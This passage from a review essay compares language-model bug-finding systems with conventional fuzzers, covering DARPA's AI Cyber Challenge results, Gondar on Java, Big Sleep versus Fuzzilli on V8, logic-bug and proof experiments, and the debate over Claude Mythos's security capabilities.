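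The Java scores are a better comparison, because all but one of the planted Java flaws appeared in the first two phases. The two agent-centred teams lead on these scores, and Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that Theori was the strongest at finding Java vulnerabilities. That conclusion is still uncertain, because Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from Apache POI, an Office file library with 7 of the 23 planted Java flaws. Theori led Team Atlanta by only 4.6 points, and three more proofs could have closed that gap.

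It is also impossible to tell which technique found each flaw, because the teams uploaded only some of their logs, and not always in order. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis-Java* describes seven tools in the team's Java system, four of which use a model, and notes that the team lacks full logs for its own review. Even complete logs might not settle the question, because a model and a fuzzer can both contribute to the same find. A model may write an input that almost triggers a crash, and the fuzzer may then add that input to its corpus and trigger the crash after a few mutations.

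### What ordinary fuzzing found

To get around this problem, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a control without a language model. They searched for the same planted vulnerabilities using many copies of a conventional fuzzer that shared inputs with each other.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by parallel fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams | 8 | 14 | 22 |
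| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ordinary fuzzing, the control, found more than half of the vulnerabilities, including three-quarters of those in C. If DARPA's count of 54 defines a find the same way, then the teams and ordinary fuzzing found 32 of the same vulnerabilities, and ordinary fuzzing found two that all seven teams missed.

The control had a large advantage because it fuzzed only the targets that could reach a planted flaw, while the teams had to divide their effort among as many as 55 targets for a single project. Each target got 16 cores for up to six hours, and a vulnerability counted as found if any of three runs triggered it. The control was at a disadvantage in other ways. It used the default OSS-Fuzz settings, while five teams brought seeds they had collected before the final. It also used only 8,906 CPU-hours in total, which would cost roughly $460 at 5 cents an hour. The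 seven teams together spent about $355,000, though that also paid for patching and for searching the other targets.

The result for C also depends on the organisers' choices. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks contained 21 of the 40 planted C flaws, and the organisers made most of those 21 easy to fuzz because they wanted those challenges to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. The 75% is therefore not an estimate of what share of real C vulnerabilities fuzzing would find. OSS-Fuzz has already removed many of the easy ones from projects it has tested for years.

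The 22 vulnerabilities that only the teams found are the best evidence from the final that models help. Triggering some of them required a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form. Others could be reached only by input that matched a regular expression or used a compression format or text encoding that a model can read in the source and reproduce. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to language models, because nearly every team had parallel fuzzing but only a few had other improvements to it. Their clearest case is the team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, which added only model-written inputs to parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the control missed.

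However, 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the teams received a recent code change and knew that any planted flaw would be in it. The control did not use that information. A conventional fuzzer can also be steered towards changed code, so some of the 15 may be due to the information about the change rather than the model.

The teams' failures on easy vulnerabilities were mostly engineering problems. Wireshark's 47 targets took up about 455 MB each and filled some systems' disks. One systemd flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input, so systems that checked each input once threw away valid proofs. Detecting an integer overflow in a video decoder required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

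Some of the researchers had a stake in the results. The published version of the study lists affiliations with Georgia Tech, Texas A&M and the company SIFT, which were home to three of the teams, and with Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the competition. The first author led Team Atlanta's Java group, and the control fuzzer came from Team Atlanta's software. These ties are a reason for caution about the study's ranking of the teams. They are less of a concern for the control, because a high score for ordinary fuzzing makes the competitors' systems look less impressive.

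### Gondar, a controlled test on Java

A later experiment with a refined version of Team Atlanta's Java system isolates the model's contribution much better than the final could. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this version, Gondar, with the fuzzer it contains, Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java built on libFuzzer.

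Java prevents most of the memory errors that sanitizers catch in C. Many vulnerabilities in Java programs instead involve a sink, a call that is dangerous if an attacker controls its arguments, such as one that opens a file or runs a system command. Jazzer's sanitizers check these calls. For example, they report a vulnerability if an input makes the program run a command called `jazze`. The fuzzer therefore has to reach the sink and get the right value into its arguments.

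Gondar divides the work as follows:

1. A conventional code-analysis tool lists every sink of a chosen type. Simple rules and a model then discard those that look unreachable or harmless.
2. An exploration agent reads the functions between the fuzz target and a sink and writes a Python script that builds an input. If the input falls short, a debugger shows how far it got, and the agent tries again.
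3. When any input reaches a sink, whether it came from the agent or from Jazzer, an exploitation agent tries to turn it into one that triggers the sanitizer.
4. All of these inputs go into Jazzer's corpus, and Jazzer keeps mutating them throughout.

A backdoor planted in the Jenkins build server for the challenge's semifinal shows what the agents add. It opens only if the SHA-256 hash of a request header matches the hash of the phrase "breakin the law". The comparison tracing described earlier fails here. It would copy the expected hash into the header, but the program would then hash that value again and get something else. A model can read the phrase in the source and put it in the header. (A dictionary of the program's text constants would also contain the phrase.)

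The benchmark has 54 vulnerabilities in 22 projects. Jazzer and Gondar ran on three cores for 12 hours per fuzz target, except in one Jazzer run that used 50 cores for 24 hours.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, large run | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer steered towards the vulnerable sinks | 12 | $98 |
| Simple agent told the vulnerable sink (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 16 | $117 |
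| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

Jazzer found no additional vulnerabilities when given 33 times as much processor time. It reached the vulnerable sink in 29 cases instead of 26, but could not exploit 21 of the 29, usually because the input had to meet complicated conditions.

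Fleischer and colleagues emphasise that Gondar with the best models costs less than the large Jazzer run, but the results with cheaper models are stronger evidence that Gondar is cost-effective. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, it found 29 vulnerabilities for only $50 more than the ordinary Jazzer run, which found 8. These costs exclude paying the people who built the system, but on this benchmark the money is much better spent on a model than on more cores.

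Both of Gondar's agents contribute to its results. With GPT-5, the full system reached 42 vulnerable sinks and exploited 37. Without the exploitation agent it exploited only 18, and without the exploration agent it reached only 29. Seven of the benchmark's vulnerabilities needed both the agents and the fuzzer, since neither Jazzer alone nor the agents' own inputs triggered them. Typically, a model wrote an input that was close to working, and Jazzer mutated it into one that triggered the vulnerability. The agents had already benefited from inputs that Jazzer found, so seven may understate how much the combination matters.

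Gondar includes Jazzer but did not find everything Jazzer did. Its best version found 41 vulnerabilities, including 35 of the 46 that the large Jazzer run missed, which implies that it missed two of the eight that run found. The study gives one count per configuration, so small differences between models may be chance, but the gap between Jazzer's 8 and Gondar's 41 is far too large to be.

A more serious concern is that Fleischer and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. They took 19 of its 54 vulnerabilities from public records and 20 from the AI Cyber Challenge, and planted the other 15. All 54 involve sinks, and they cover exactly the 12 types that Gondar supports. Gondar is also given the type to look for. The result shows that models greatly improve Jazzer on this class of vulnerability, but they probably improve it less across all Java bugs.

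Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The researchers say 32 of the 54 vulnerabilities had never been public in a form the models could have trained on, and the simple agent did much worse with the same model.

Most of the vulnerabilities that Gondar found and Jazzer missed required a structured file, such as an archive, an XML document or a compiled Java class. Jazzer started with OSS-Fuzz's seeds where they existed and otherwise with none. Giving it a few valid files of each kind, which a person can easily do, would have made it a stronger baseline and shown how much of Gondar's lead comes from knowing the format and how much from working out the attack.

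## 2026: bug-finding agents and fuzzers on the same code

Project Zero's AFL experiment on SQLite had a weak baseline and the benefit of hindsight, but Project Zero's next comparison avoided both problems. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the bugs that two of Google's systems reported in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, between April and September 2026.

Big Sleep now runs automatically once a day, reviewing new changes to V8 and writing a test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli is a coverage-guided fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. Many copies of it run continuously, and the first ones usually pick up a change within a few hours.

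Fuzzilli is a specialised tool for JavaScript engines, which makes it a much stronger baseline than AFL was for SQLite. Big Sleep is not an LLM-guided fuzzer, so the comparison can't show whether a model would improve Fuzzilli.

### Which reports to count

The winner changes with the way of counting.

| Reports on V8, April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
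| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep leads in total reports partly because it reported many configuration and integration problems, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. These are real bugs, but they have little effect on security.

Duplicates inflate Fuzzilli's lead in reports labelled as vulnerabilities. ClusterFuzz, the Google system that sorts crashes and files the reports, distinguishes bugs by the function calls active when the program crashed, so one bug can produce several reports. On 11 May, for example, it filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day because the test case no longer crashed V8. Groß thinks the developers had probably just fixed the same bug under another report.

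Counting only vulnerabilities that led to a fix is the fairest of the three methods, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie. Chance could easily produce the 45 to 37 split, since 82 coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than 40% of the time. This method may also undercount bugs for the system that finds them second, because it leaves out reports that developers marked as duplicates.

The two systems' reports overlapped by 25%. If that is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the systems found about 16 in common, Big Sleep alone found 29 and Fuzzilli alone found 21. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug soon after the first report, before the slower system can find it.

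Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both systems could have found about 60% of them. Even on that estimate, around 40% were within reach of only one system, which is a good reason to run both, as Groß recommends.

Groß did not compare costs. Engineers had put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but not Big Sleep, and nobody had tuned either system for a low cost per bug. The tie therefore doesn't show which system a maintainer should choose if they can afford only one.

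### Logic bugs

A logic bug breaks an invariant, a rule the program should follow, and rarely causes a crash. For example, if the image parser `parse` returned the second letter of the name instead of the first, no sanitizer would report an error.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. Pogorelec (2026) describes the set-up in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The test used 21 known bugs: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression libraries (three in zstd and one in Brotli). The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the fix. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input produced a different result in the fixed version.

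| Method | Found without the invariant | Found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs, where the model tries to prove the code correct and looks for where the proof fails | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that take a chosen path | 0 | 2 |

With the invariant, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading code for symbolic execution, but the engine confirmed only two.

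Fuzzing was at a disadvantage from the start because, without the invariant, the fuzzer had no oracle for these bugs. It might have generated an input that triggered one, but it had no way to identify that input among millions and submit it. An agent that reads the code submits only inputs it has already flagged as suspicious.

The result with the invariant is more surprising. A model given the invariant can write it into the fuzz target as a check, which should give the fuzzer the oracle it lacked. Fuzzing still found only one of the 21 bugs. The model may have written poor checks, or the fuzzer may never have reached the faulty behaviour, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

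A stronger baseline was possible for some of the bugs. A fuzzer could compare image-png's output with another PNG library's, as the deep-learning fuzzers compare a CPU's results with a GPU's. People also design oracles for specific kinds of logic bug. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents a case study on bugs that bypass site isolation, the barrier between websites in a browser. The result of zero is therefore good evidence against fuzzing for logic bugs without a suitable oracle, but weak evidence against fuzzing with a well-designed one.

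All 21 bugs were public, some since 2016, so the model may have seen them in training. That could raise the scores, but it does not easily explain the gap between methods, because all four used the same model.

Comparing models that use the same method better isolates the model's contribution. In code review without the invariant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Coverage-guided fuzzers cannot improve at this task in a comparable way, because running them for longer does not give them an oracle.

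Anthropic also used these methods to look for new bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. Rust is supposed to reject such programs, but its compiler had accepted this one for more than seven years. The compiler fuzzers in the earlier section would have missed this bug because they detect only compiler crashes and hangs. A fuzzer that also ran the compiled programs under Miri, a checker that detects this error, might have caught it.

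Anthropic describes the Rust problems as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Some of its other finds are vulnerabilities, including a macOS flaw that lets an attacker gain extra privileges. The benchmark runs turned up 316 bugs outside the set of 21, and 127 of them were new.

### Checks written by a model and attacked by a fuzzer

CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, has a model write the missing checks. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on the system, explains how it works:

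1. An agent reviews part of a program. If it judges the code safe, it must state the conditions that make it safe.
2. The system inserts these conditions into the source as assertions, which stop the program if they are false.
3. A fuzzer such as libFuzzer or Jazzer tries to break the assertions. It keeps inputs that come closer to breaking one, even if they reach no new code.
4. When an assertion fails, the agent decides whether it has found a vulnerability or written a bad assertion, which it then corrects.

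A flaw in the colour-management library Little CMS shows why step 3 matters. The library checks that an image's pixel format matches its colour space, but a wildcard value skips the check. A malicious file can then declare 13 colour channels where the library expects one. The failure occurs only later, when a different function reads 13 values from a buffer meant for a single four-byte pixel.

An agent reading the check may well conclude that the code is safe. A fuzzer gets no signal when the two channel counts first differ, because the mismatch triggers no new branch. The assertion `fmt.channels == cs.channels` fixes both problems by making the agent's assumption explicit and giving the fuzzer a much closer target than the eventual crash.

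On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other agent-based systems, including the one Team Atlanta used to win DARPA's challenge. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. All the systems in the benchmark comparisons use models, so the results support combining an agent with a fuzzer more than they show how much the assertions add to ordinary fuzzing. Running the same fuzzer with and without the assertions would measure that directly.

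The assertions can also expose unsafe code that remains after developers fix a bug. In GPSD, which reads data from satellite-navigation receivers, CODE-AUGUR generated an assertion that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of an array. After developers fixed an overflow in one function, the sanitizers no longer reported anything, but the assertion still failed because about ten other pieces of code copied the number from incoming data without checking it.

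If the model misreads a function, CODE-AUGUR adds a wrong assertion to the program, and the fuzzer then wastes time on false alarms or misses the bug. Most of its assertions so far are simple limits on numbers and array sizes. These help with memory errors like the one in Little CMS, but many of the logic bugs in Anthropic's test may need more complex assertions.

### Proofs about fuzz targets

A fuzzer tries some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs that Anthropic and the company Theorem produced about 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz.

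For each of 239 existing fuzz targets, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A small, trusted program in the proof assistant Rocq checked each proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

Trying to prove code safe can reveal a bug that a fuzzer is unlikely to hit. To prove `parse` safe, Claude would have to show that the length byte never exceeds 16 when the function copies the name. Nothing in the code guarantees that, so the proof fails at the copy, however hard `PIX1` is to guess.

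Claude found bugs this way that had gone undetected for years, and it wrote patches for them. This is a cleaner comparison than the OpenSSL case, where the model mainly contributed a target that called different functions. Here the target and the kinds of failure were the same as in fuzzing, so a missing target cannot explain why fuzzers did not find a bug. Some of the bugs might still need larger inputs than fuzzers normally try, or different memory limits from those on OSS-Fuzz's machines.

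The guarantees apply only to particular targets on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, so they do not show that all 123 libraries are free of bugs. Anthropic also failed to prove some targets and is publishing specifications for them.

### What maintainers received

Outside experiments, maintainers have to check these systems' reports and fix the bugs. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) gives a detailed account by the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. In October 2026 the maintainer applied to OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Two weeks later 372 reports arrived, each with a way to reproduce the bug.

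Pancake tested the reports and spotted no false positives. Radare2 had already been through years of static analysis and fuzzing with sanitizers, and pancake had fixed the bugs that Daybreak, a rival service from OpenAI, found earlier in the year. This is strong evidence that the scanner found many bugs that earlier work had missed.

The radare2 reports are weaker evidence that agents beat fuzzers. Radare2 has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, so large parts of it may never have had a good fuzz target. Some of the reported bugs are reads and writes outside a buffer, which a fuzzer with the right target could have found. Others are problems that AddressSanitizer cannot detect, such as a patch file that escapes a sandbox and runs shell commands.

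Pancake says Anthropic's private software around the model deserves a lot of the credit for the findings. That software builds radare2 with AddressSanitizer, runs it and verifies each finding, so the agent relies on a bug detector that fuzzers also use.

Many of the patches suggested in the reports fixed a symptom but not its cause, or missed similar bugs nearby. Pancake's employer allowed two weeks for the work, and pancake fixed about 200 of the bugs in four days with help from several coding agents. A search for similar mistakes then expanded the list to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates.

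Accuracy also looks encouraging across a larger group of projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a scan of 281 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and judged 90.8% of those 1,900 to be real. By 22 May, maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports they received, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects.

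Only 8% of the candidates have been reviewed. If Anthropic sent out the most convincing ones first, the rest will contain a higher share of false alarms. An acknowledgement may mean only that a maintainer has read the report, so the number of fixes is a more cautious measure.

Large companies report similar numbers of bugs. According to pancake, Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos found. A ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page reports that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April. These totals show that the model is useful to defenders, but without a fuzzing run on the same code, we can't tell how many of the bugs required a model to find.

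### The dispute over Mythos

Unlike fuzzing studies, risk assessments try to estimate what an attacker could do with a model, and finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* says that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, moved from largely hypothetical cyber risks to real incidents, such as state-level attackers using AI for partly autonomous attacks. These incidents are evidence of misuse, but they don't show how much a model contributed to finding flaws compared with a fuzzer.

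Anthropic's own *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It calls the model strikingly capable at security tasks. One of its tests used about 1,000 repositories from OSS-Fuzz. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs in this test, while the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced only a single, less serious crash at the third of the test's levels.

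That test compared a new Claude model only with older ones, so it helps track risk but doesn't show how a model compares with a fuzzer. All the programs had been through OSS-Fuzz, so the ten successes suggest that fuzzing had left exploitable flaws behind. As with OpenSSL, though, the existing fuzz targets may never have reached the faulty code.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks, more than its ability to find them. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Coverage-guided fuzzers find crashes but don't build exploits, so they provide no baseline for this ability.

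The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Neither kind of test compares the model with a fuzzer on real software.

Critics questioned how typical the successes were. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that Anthropic had presented selected successes without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Security contractors had largely agreed with the model's severity ratings, but that is little evidence of how often it flags safe code. The later reviews of 1,900 candidates partly answer this objection. By late May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security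 specialists were reacting more calmly than governments.

In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence. It concluded that Mythos' jump in exploiting flaws was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The number of published vulnerabilities rose after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos, but so did spending on finding them, as the summary on jc-aiwiki explains.

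The count could therefore have risen even if the new model were no better at finding flaws than the old one. Epoch AI is right to question how much the model contributed, but its analysis cannot compare that contribution with fuzzing. That comparison would require spending the same amount on fuzzing the same projects.
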